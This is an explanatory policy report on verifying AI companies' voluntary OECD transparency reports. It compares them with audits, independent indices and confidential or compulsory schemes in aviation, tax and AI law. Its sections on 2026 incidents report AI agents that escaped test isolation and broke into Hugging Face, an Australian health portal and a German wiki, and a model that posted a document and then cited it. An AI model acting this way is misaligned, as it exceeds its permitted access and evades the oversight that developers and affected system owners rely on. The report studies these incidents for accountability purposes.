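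A change in answers doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice. Companies may learn what the OECD wants to read, or a new employee may interpret a question differently. Asking organisations when they adopted each practice would help to distinguish changes in practice from changes in reporting. It would also provide some information about the past without waiting another year. The first comparison based on identical questions could come in 2027, if the OECD keeps version 2.0 largely unchanged and enough organisations report again.

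### What volunteers can still show

One credible report is enough to show that a practice is feasible. If a trade association objects that small firms cannot assess what an AI agent might do, an official can point to the firm with fewer than ten employees that checks which tools each agent can access. It does not matter here that the firm volunteered. The official would need to check that the firm does what it describes and that other firms face similar costs, because a hospital may be unable to afford a safeguard that Google can.

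Low figures can also be informative. If the organisations that report are at least as careful as those that do not, a practice is probably more common among them than in the industry as a whole. In 2025 the OECD found limited use of watermarks and similar tools among 20 organisations that had volunteered to describe their safeguards, so it would be surprising if such tools were common among companies that did not report. A low figure like this is a better basis for policy than a high one such as 77%, which could be true of the volunteers but far too high for everyone else.

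The argument is weaker for figures drawn from written answers, such as the count of eight organisations that assess the whole system around an agent, because these figures are only minimums. An organisation that ticks "Not currently implemented" for agent controls gives much firmer evidence, because it published something unflattering about itself when it could have stayed silent.

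## Can outsiders check the reports and score the companies?

Outsiders can check some answers in a company's report to the OECD, mainly those about public documents or work that other organisations took part in. They can rarely check what a company does internally unless it cooperates or a court compels it. The OECD does not verify the reports, so customers, researchers, journalists, auditors and regulators have to do any checking.

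### What a report leaves open

When a company reports that outside experts red-team its models, readers may want to know whether this already happens, how often, and whether the testing catches serious faults. Even detailed answers seldom cover all of this. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes work with more than 100 external red-teamers before the launch of GPT-4o. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. This claim is specific and concerns work already done, but OpenAI also wrote that red-teaming "may also be carried out periodically", which commits it to no schedule. It referred readers to a system card for a detailed description of the GPT-4o work.

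Most organisations gave less. Bogen and colleagues found few metrics in the first 24 reports and often could not tell whether a practice was in force or only planned. They say this is partly because the OECD designed the scheme to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work.

Outsiders can test a reported metric, whereas a statement such as "we conduct rigorous red-teaming" gives them no result to reproduce. If a company reported that its filters blocked 97% of 10,000 attempted attacks, an auditor could ask for the attacks and run them again. The figure could mislead if the company had chosen easy attacks, but the auditor would see that too.

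Links cause a different problem, because a company can change the linked page after it files its report. Most answers in Anthropic's first report, filed in April 2025, refer to the company's Transparency Hub. By July 2026, the Hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page described how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a California law that took effect that January. Anthropic almost certainly wrote that passage after filing the report, so a reader who follows the old reference now finds newer claims.

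References to dated documents are easier to check later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog that dates each version, so a reader can at least establish which version the company's first report referred to. Version 2.1 was in force when the company filed that report, and Anthropic had issued six more versions by July 2026.

### Comparing a report with other publications

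The easiest check is to compare a company's report with its other public documents. In version 2.0, for example, the OECD asks who has final accountability for decisions about AI risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on responsibility for risk management and on responding to critical safety incidents, including external reporting. If OpenAI's answers to the OECD differed from these sections, at least one of the documents would be wrong or out of date, but a match would show only that OpenAI is consistent, because the same staff may have written both.

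Outsiders can check some claims against public facts. For example, Anthropic says it publishes a card or an addendum with every model release, and anyone can test this by comparing its releases with its published cards and addenda. Outsiders can also check whether a company runs a bug bounty programme, holds a safety certificate or belongs to a standards body.

Confirmation from another organisation is stronger evidence. OpenAI reported in 2025 that METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test AI models, had examined its o1 model. It also reported agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Any of the four could contradict OpenAI if it had misdescribed their work. In version 2.0 of its form, the OECD asks whether any national institute takes part in an organisation's evaluations. This answer may be the easiest on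 the form to verify.

A company's own disclosures can also reveal the limits of a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The filters are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but they did not cover the contractors' chats until April 2026. During those months, the company could have truthfully told the OECD that it had such filters, and a reader would have learned about the exception only by comparing that statement with the risk report.

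This method is harder on companies that publish more. If Anthropic had not issued a risk report, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with its claims about filters. A company with the same gap but fewer publications would look better.

### Independent scores

Several research groups score AI companies using evidence from outside the OECD scheme. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. IBM, which has never filed a report with the OECD, came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

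This index is useful for checking companies' answers about their public documentation. If a company tells the OECD that it publishes the sources of its training data, the indicators on data should show whether it does. But a company gets a point for disclosing information, and the point is not evidence that the information is true.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on more than disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has reviewers grade companies in six domains. In earlier editions, the reviewers used public documents and companies' survey answers. In this edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five domains. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and used a wider range of outside testers. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

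None of the three failing companies has filed a report with the OECD, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each filed twice. But companies that already have safety work to show are more likely to report, and the index gives marks for openness itself, so this pattern doesn't mean that reporting makes companies safer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without ever reporting.

The grades can support a company's answer about external testing, as they do for OpenAI, but they cannot show whether a particular safeguard works. In July 2026, the month the index came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The reviewers had probably finished most of their work by then.

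*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a score for the OECD reports. It uses a detailed rubric based on eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The commitments date from 2023 and resemble the G7's Code of Conduct, with promises on red-teaming, information sharing, security, watermarks and research. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

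An analyst could apply much of that rubric to the OECD reports and see where a company claims more than its public record supports. But a zero for model weight security could mean either that the security is poor or that the company chose not to disclose its measures.

These projects rank three different companies first, partly because they cover different companies and measure different things. A buyer should look at the indicators closest to the answer in question and ignore the overall rank. That would also avoid some of the unfairness that companies feared when the Tokyo researchers showed them a trial ranking.

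### Outside audits

An auditor with access to a company's systems and staff could check answers that outsiders cannot verify from public documents. To check a claim about secure testing, the auditor could inspect the network settings and try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. To check a claim about release decisions, the auditor could ask to see who approved each of the last five releases, when, and on what evidence. These checks would show whether the practice is in use and how often the company follows it.

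An auditor can more easily confirm that a company follows a practice than establish that the practice works. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company red-teams every model without knowing how many faults the red team missed. One way to estimate this is to plant known weaknesses in a test system and count how many the team finds.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders this sort of access. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

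Those rules matter because the company helps choose its assessors. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models by 2025. Their experience should help them find problems, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish harsh findings. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports and covers how to select reviewers and what access they get.

Government could take over part of the selection of auditors by licensing them. A policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) lists licensing evaluators among the functions that a federal law on catastrophic AI risks might cover. A licence would give readers some assurance that an auditor is competent, but the auditor might still depend on fees from the company it audits.

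None of these reviews is an audit of an OECD report. An assessor who studies OpenAI's monitoring may confirm the company's answers on monitoring without checking its answers on copyright or insider threats. Bogen and colleagues therefore want each report to identify which parts an auditor has examined. Without that detail, readers may assume that an audit of one safeguard covers all the others.

### Legal liability for false statements

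A company that files a false report may break laws unrelated to the OECD. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Companies that join voluntary schemes are not exempt. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary data protection scheme between the EU and the United States.

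Under securities law, which protects investors, a company may be liable for a false statement of fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. In the main type of fraud claim, the investor must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

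These laws work best against specific claims. Suppose a listed company reports that independent experts test every model before release, and an employee later says the company skipped the tests for two models. A regulator, unlike an outside researcher, could demand the test records, which would probably show whether the company's claim was true. If the company had instead written that it is "committed to rigorous testing", a court might treat the phrase as ordinary self-promotion that no investor would rely on.

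A customer who sues for misrepresentation generally has to show that they relied on the false statement, but the two regulators don't have to show reliance. Few consumers will have read an OECD report, and a business customer may have relied on a contract instead. Customers could solve this by writing the relevant answers from the report into the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach. The OECD's terms may help customers a little, because companies take sole responsibility for the accuracy of what they submit.

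Liability, like the OECD's rule on delisting, may encourage companies to give vague answers, without the numbers and dates that outsiders need to check a claim. Legal action also usually comes after the damage, so it can punish a false report but rarely helps someone who is choosing a supplier now.

### The 2026 incidents and the companies' reports

Anthropic and OpenAI filed reports in mid-2026, and both disclosed that year that their models had entered outside systems during tests. This looks like a good chance to compare what companies report with what happened.

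OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the most serious of its incidents. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

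While reviewing earlier activity, OpenAI found that one of its agents had also entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, the company identified this breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

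The table shows what the two companies told the OECD in April 2025 and what the OECD asked in 2026. It does not include the companies' 2026 answers.

| Subject | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 | Version 2.0 of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure testing | Access for authorised users only, with logs and monitoring | Refers to its website | Boxes for isolated test environments, limits on outbound internet access and other measures |
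| Agents | Real-time monitoring to "track and enforce safe behavior" | No mention | Boxes for identifying agent risks and for controls |
| Sharing information about incidents | Shares insights about attacks with other AI laboratories | Has an agreement to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, and refers to its website | Boxes for sharing publicly, with partners and with regulators |

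OpenAI's answer on secure testing is consistent with the Hugging Face incident. The measures it listed mainly keep unauthorised people out of a test environment and record what happens there. In the incident, the models got out of the test environment, and OpenAI had not mentioned any limits on their internet access. A careful reader might have noticed the omission in 2025, but could not have known whether OpenAI had no such limits or had just not reported them.

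The answer on agents comes closest to a contradiction. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it monitored advanced agents in real time, yet it took about two months to identify the Australian breach. The statement was more than a year old by then and may never have applied to models under test, so it could have been true when OpenAI filed it. But readers could not safely infer from it that the monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaved.

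A company can promise to share insights about incidents with other laboratories without saying how soon it will warn the owner of a system that its model has entered. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. The OECD's version 2.0 questions on sharing reports with third parties do not cover deadlines, so a company that gave a late warning could still tick the box for reporting to regulators.

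The 2026 answers would be almost as hard to contradict, because a company that restricts internet access in only some of its tests can truthfully tick the box. The timing also makes the answers harder to check. The OECD lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter, before the company's first disclosure at the end of July. It lists OpenAI's under the third quarter, without showing whether the company filed before or after disclosing the Hugging Face incident.

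The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either company's reports were true, but it does suggest better questions. The OECD could ask what share of hazardous tests a company runs without internet access, who checks the isolation before a test starts, and how quickly the company notifies the owner of an affected system.

### Who found the incidents

According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after third parties had reported them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that company officials had known about it but decided not to disclose it.

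OpenAI said the wiki episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under that definition, a company could tell the OECD that it shares information about incidents and still not disclose an episode like this one. Participants in the OECD's 2024 pilot had complained that the term "significant incidents" was ambiguous.

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted broader disclosure criteria that cover unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, even when nobody is harmed (The Standard: *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, 2026). It published six cases at the same time, including one in which a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source.

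Published criteria give outsiders a more definite standard to hold OpenAI to than a ticked box does. If a journalist uncovers an escape that meets the criteria and OpenAI has not published it, readers can ask why. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams investigate cases before the company decides which to disclose. OpenAI also warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. An analyst who counted six cases for OpenAI and none for a company without a disclosure policy could not tell from those counts which company has safer models.

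### A division of labour

The Tokyo researchers have proposed a way to organise the checking. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, a presentation for the international network of AI safety institutes, divided the work between three groups:

- **AI safety institutes, the OECD and the United Nations** would help companies write accurate reports, with advice before and after filing.
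- **Government agencies and courts** would prohibit unfair or deceptive practices.
- **Civil society, journalists, academics and the market** would detect and deter false claims, and help the public understand the reports.

The institutes would advise on technical matters, offer templates and tutorials, and spread good practice. Japan's institute had already published guidance on red-teaming, and the researchers suggested it could extend this to help with writing reports. Ema holds posts at both the institute and the University of Tokyo, so she knows what the institute can do, but she is also proposing a larger role for her own organisation.

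The proposal requires no new body, and companies may speak more openly to an adviser than to an inspector. An institute that knows how to isolate a test environment could tell a company that its draft answer doesn't mention internet access. The presentation lists testing in isolated environments among the technical matters that the reports cover. It lists no technical matters for governance and incident management, so it is less clear how the institutes would improve the answers on sharing incidents.

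The plan's main weakness is that no group has both access to a company and the job of checking its report. The institutes would advise, the authorities would normally wait for signs of deception, and journalists would have to rely on leaks and visible damage. A false answer about an internal procedure could go undetected for years. Institutes that already test a company's models could help by confirming which tests they took part in, but an institute that helped to write a report should not verify it.

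### Would verification reduce the number of reports?

Checking the reports would make each one more useful. Suppose 100 companies answer a question about a practice that 60 of them follow. Of those that do, 57 report it, but so do 20 of the other 40, perhaps because they interpret the question loosely. A buyer who sees the practice in a report can be 74% confident that the company follows it (57 of 77). If audits cut the false claims from 20 to 4, the figure would rise to 93% (57 of 61).

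Companies with good practices would benefit too, because verification would distinguish them from competitors that make the same claims without doing the work. Bogen and colleagues warn that if nobody understands how companies carry out what they report, both readers and companies may come to see the reports as a compliance exercise or public relations.

However, participation is voluntary, and preparing for an audit could take weeks, whereas the OECD expects the questionnaire to take a few hours. Large companies can spare that time, but a firm with eight employees may not be able to. Ema and colleagues found that even without audits, some companies struggled to get internal approval, especially in Japan, where the first deadline also clashed with the end of the financial year. Verification might also make companies less candid, because a vague answer is easier to defend to an auditor than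 a precise one.

The harm from having fewer reports would depend on how they are used. Estimates of industry practice would be little worse, as they are already unreliable because the companies volunteer. A buyer would probably prefer 30 verified reports to 60 unverified ones, as long as the 30 included the supplier it was considering. The greatest loss would be examples from small firms, which other small firms can learn from even if the examples are unaudited.

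The OECD could keep most participants by making verification optional and marking the verified answers. Small firms could still report without it, and large developers that declined would have to explain to customers why they had refused when a competitor had accepted. But companies would choose their strongest answers for verification and leave the weakest unchecked.

Random spot checks would avoid that. Suppose an independent body picked ten of the 60 published reports at random and checked the answer to the same question in each. If 12 of the 60 companies had answered falsely, the body would have about a 91% chance of picking at least one of them. If only three had, the chance would be about 43%. Checking ten reports would cost far less than auditing every company, and the one-in-six chance of being checked would still give each company a reason to be accurate. Companies would have to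 agree to the checks when they file, and some would refuse. The results would also give analysts their first estimate of how often a ticked box is wrong.

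## Would confidential or compulsory reports give better evidence?

Confidential reports would probably give better evidence about failures, and compulsory reports would show more reliably how common a practice is. Public reports like the OECD's are still the most useful for finding out what a particular company says it does. Governments have tried all these designs in other fields, as the table shows, and several are now combining them in AI law.

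| Scheme | Who reports | Who sees the original answers | What the public sees | Use in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework on terrorist content (voluntary, public) | Online platforms | Everyone | The reports | Australia cited its lack of uptake as a reason for compulsion |
| Australian notices on terrorist content (compulsory, partly public) | Platforms that the regulator chooses | The regulator | A summary that names companies | Oversight of the same platforms |
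| US Aviation Safety Reporting System (voluntary, confidential) | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other individuals | Analysts at NASA | Reports without names | A rule on conduct in the cockpit |
| Country-by-country tax reports (compulsory, confidential) | Large multinational companies | Tax authorities | Totals and averages | Estimates for the global minimum tax |

### The OECD's earlier voluntary scheme

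The OECD had already tried voluntary public reports on another subject. On 3 May 2022 it launched a questionnaire for online platforms about how they deal with terrorist and violent extremist content. The OECD says the questionnaire took two years to develop with more than 100 experts, covers 12 topics, and is meant to suit platforms of all sizes. All 38 OECD member countries supported it.

The OECD does not appear to have published how many reports it received. But in March 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, checked six large platforms: Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit. None had used the framework, according to eSafety's *Tech companies grilled on how they are tackling terror and violent extremism*.

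More platforms began to publish their own reports on terrorist content. *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online 2022* (Llanos, 2022) found that five of the 50 most popular services published such reports at the time of the OECD's first survey, 11 at the second and 15 at the third. The number reached 17 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online*. Among the 50 services that people used most to spread such content, however, the number fell from eight to six.

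Some of those 50 services belong to extremist groups or their sympathisers, who have no interest in reporting. Small size was less of an obstacle, since Llanos mentions that Justpaste.it, a site run by one person, published a report. Voluntary reporting therefore spread among well-known companies and largely missed the services where the problem was worst. The AI scheme could have the same gap.

Llanos also found that the platforms' own reports differed so much in content that they were hard to combine or compare. Companies had little incentive to publish, because critics could use an admission of error against them in court or in the press.

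The AI scheme has done better with large companies, and both Google and Microsoft have submitted reports in both years. This may be partly because its questions are mostly about procedures, which are easier to discuss in public than failures. The OECD's *Online safety and well-being* concedes that voluntary online safety measures have proved limited, but counts it as a major step that the terrorist-content framework showed countries can agree on a common reporting standard.

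### What Australia learned by compelling answers

In March 2024 eSafety sent legal notices to the six platforms and gave them 49 days to answer detailed questions. A year later it published a summary that named the companies. Many of the answers were of a kind that companies rarely volunteer:

- Telegram, WhatsApp and Meta's Messenger had no measures to detect livestreamed terrorism.
- Threads, another Meta service, took 2.5 days on average to respond to users' reports of terrorist content.
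- On YouTube, Google matched only exact copies of known terrorist material. After the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, Meta had found more than 800 versions of the attacker's video within days.
- In 11 months, Google received 258 user reports about suspected dangerous content, including terrorist material, made by its AI model Gemini. It could not say how many of these reports it had confirmed.

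An analyst can count missing safeguards here without guessing what a blank answer means. But even a legal notice did not get answers from everyone. eSafety issued Telegram a penalty of A$957,780 for responding more than five months late. X challenged the notice before a tribunal, so the summary has no answers from X.

In July 2025 eSafety also clarified that the 258 reports were not all about terrorism, and withdrew a statement about how Google checks files in its Drive service. A regulator can compel a company to answer, but it still has to define its terms and check that it has understood the reply.

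The results do not describe the industry as a whole, because eSafety chose platforms based on evidence that extremists were exploiting them. This is a sensible choice for a regulator that wants to fix the worst problems.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) presents this as the background to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it set up with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1976.

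Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system to report mistakes and hazards, including their own. The FAA pays for it, but NASA receives the reports. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that this separates the people who report lapses from the people who enforce aviation rules.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can warn the responsible organisation without identifying the reporter.
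2. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
3. NASA removes all identifying information and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
4. Analysts code the most useful reports by fixed categories, and colleagues check the coding before the reports enter a public database.
5. NASA destroys the originals.

The telephone call is a considerable advantage over the OECD's scheme, where an analyst who finds an answer ambiguous usually has to guess. Destroying the originals protects reporters, but it also means nobody can later check an account against its source.

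Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

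By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, but organisations often act on them anyway. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the reporting system's director also credited its reports with a broader reform, the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight.

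The number of aviation safety reports is poor evidence of how safe flying is. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back to 106,087 by 2023. A rise can mean more flights, more mistakes, or more people willing to report them. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people have often treated the reports as a statistically valid data set when they are not. The reports are voluntary, like the OECD's, and are useful for discovering hazards and how they arise.

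### Would the aviation model work for AI?

Removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are far fewer AI companies. If a report described an agent that escaped from a test and broke into a platform for sharing models, anyone who followed the news in 2026 would know which company was involved.

Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend, but an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from the employer. A regulator's promise not to punish would not prevent either. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, addresses part of this problem. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it bars developers from stopping covered employees from disclosing activities that they reasonably believe endanger public health or safety.

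The AI industry also has a confidential arrangement, the Frontier Model Forum agreement that Anthropic mentioned in its first report to the OECD. Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear in detail how they use the agreement. It may help the members a good deal, but small developers and government officials have no public database like aviation's to consult.

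The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that people too often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk building systems that do none of them well. The distinction is useful here because a warning to a competitor about a new type of attack has to be fast and technical, while a report to a government also has to establish what happened and who was responsible.

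### Tax reports that the OECD never sees

Large multinational companies must report their revenue, profit, tax, staff and property to tax authorities for each country where they operate. Governments introduced these country-by-country reports to detect companies that move profits to places with low taxes. The OECD's *Anonymised and aggregated Country-by-Country reporting data* explains that governments could not agree in 2015 to make the reports public. They therefore publish only combined figures.

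Each tax authority adds up the reports filed in its own country and sends the tables to the OECD, so the Secretariat never sees a company's report. In the AI scheme, by contrast, the Secretariat receives every answer and, at least under the earlier rules, could also ask for unpublished information.

The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) cover more than 9,400 multinational groups in the 2023 financial year, but only 60 of the 109 jurisdictions that could have sent tables did so. Five of the rest had received no reports, and many of the other 44 had received too few to publish anything without revealing an individual company's data.

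The tax figures also show how a change from voluntary to compulsory reporting can make earlier and later data hard to compare. In 2016, the first year of the data, some jurisdictions let companies choose whether to file. The OECD warns against comparing that year with later ones, because mandatory filing changed which companies were in the data. If governments made the AI reports compulsory, the answers from 2025 and 2026 would be a poor baseline for the same reason.

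### How a total can expose one company

Statisticians call each number in a table a cell. A cell that covers only one company reveals that company's figure. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook on protecting confidential statistics, gives the example of a region's only mining company, whose turnover a rival in the next region could read from the table.

A total over three companies is often not much safer. Suppose a tax authority publishes the combined revenue of three companies in a small country, which is €100 million. Company A earned €70 million, B €20 million and C €10 million.

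B can subtract its own €20 million from the total and learn that A and C earned €80 million together. B then knows that A earned at most €80 million, which is only 14% more than the true figure. If B also knows from a trade magazine that C earns about €10 million, it can work out A's revenue almost exactly.

The 14% comes from dividing C's revenue by A's (10 ÷ 70). With more companies, one would add up the revenue of all except the two largest and divide it by that of the largest:

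margin of error = (total − largest − second largest) ÷ largest

A statistical office can withhold any cell in a table that would let one company estimate another's figure to within a set margin, such as 20%. This rule catches cases that a minimum number of companies would miss. If one company earns €96 million and four others earn €1 million each, any of the four can subtract its own revenue from the published total and estimate the largest company's revenue to within about 3%.

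Withholding one figure may not be enough either. Suppose a region has three countries, with revenues of €250 million, €100 million and €50 million, and the authority withholds only the €100 million. If it also publishes the regional total of €400 million, anyone can recover the missing figure by subtraction. The authority has to withhold a second country's figure or merge two countries into one line.

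The OECD's *Guidance on the preparation of anonymised and aggregated CbCR statistics* recommends at least five reports per cell and asks governments to consider whether one company dominates. They may merge countries into groups such as "Other Africa", or into whole continents. But each government applies its own confidentiality rules, and the results vary a lot. Sweden, with 146 reports, publishes figures only by continent, while Jersey, with 16, lists 103 separate jurisdictions. Czechia withholds even the number of reports it received. Serbia and Macau each published average revenues based on two reports, from which either company could calculate the other's. (This may do little harm, since many large groups publish their worldwide revenue anyway.)

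Yes-or-no answers about AI would need a different confidentiality test. Suppose five developers confidentially tell a government whether one of their models has ever escaped from a test environment. Publishing "five out of five" would reveal every developer's answer, even though the result names no one and covers five companies. If the result were "four out of five", the one developer that had no escape would learn that all its competitors did.

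### What the tax totals were good for

The tax statistics have informed work on the global minimum tax, under which large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. To estimate how much money the tax would raise, economists need to know how much of these companies' profit is taxed at lower rates.

A country's total can hide low-taxed profit. Suppose one company earns €100 million and pays 5% tax, while another earns €100 million and pays 35%. Together they pay €40 million on €200 million, or 20%, which is above the 15% minimum. But the first company would owe another €10 million, before any exemptions. The OECD therefore asks governments for tables that separate companies taxed below 15% from those taxed at 15% or more, which show the low-taxed profit without identifying the company.

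*The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (Hugger et al., 2024), a paper by OECD economists, combined the country-by-country statistics with other data to estimate that the global minimum tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year.

According to the OECD, the statistics also show that in 2023 companies reported 25% of their foreign profits in investment hubs but had only 6% of their foreign employees there. This gap suggests tax avoidance, though the OECD cautions that totals alone cannot prove it. Companies may also have counted some profits twice, because they can include dividends from their own subsidiaries.

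Officials making AI policy would need to take the same care in deciding what to add up. They would learn little from a count of safety incidents that combined a chatbot's bad medical advice with a break-in at another company. They would have to choose the categories before collecting the data, as the OECD did with the 15% line.

### California's mix of public and confidential reports

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to developers of the most advanced models, places the heaviest duties on large companies, and has both a public and a confidential part.

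California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover governance, independent assessments, responses to incidents, and cybersecurity for the weights of unreleased models. Before releasing a new model, developers must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, including the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These rules give companies less freedom than the OECD's questionnaire, where NEC could answer a question about model weights without mentioning weights.

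Developers must report critical safety incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists some of the reports' contents, including the nature and date of the incident. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

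The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to summarize for the office the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of AI models, and it lets members of the public report incidents. An outsider's report can be valuable when a developer has not noticed an incident or does not want to classify it as one.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, according to ZwillGen. This may be difficult to do well. Only a few companies are large and advanced enough to have the full duties, so a minimum of five reports per cell could leave almost nothing to publish. But if the office describes an incident in useful detail, readers may recognise the company. It could instead publish lessons without dates or technical details, for example that test environments need a second check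 on their internet connection.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the first report will often contain guesses about the cause, so analysts would do better to use a later, corrected version.

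Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and resembles the other two laws. It also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could provide a regular outside check on companies, which both the OECD's scheme and California's incident reports lack.

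In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers. It therefore has a way to test a company's account, which the OECD does not. (How far an OECD report helps a company to comply with EU rules is a separate matter.)

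The state laws cover far fewer organisations than the OECD's questionnaire. A hospital that uses AI agents or a telephone company that buys a chatbot would have no reports to file under them, because neither develops advanced models. Even if every covered developer complied, officials would learn little from the reports about how most businesses use AI.

### What incident reporting rules have missed

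The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these rules. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and argue that it shows the need for stronger requirements to share information.

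California officials said the incident at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no report of either in this case. The state's first yearly summary could therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. A count of zero in the summary would mean only that no developer reported an incident above the threshold.

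OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public did not learn of the recent incidents through any of these reporting rules. OpenAI and others carried out useful investigations, but these were voluntary and limited in scope.

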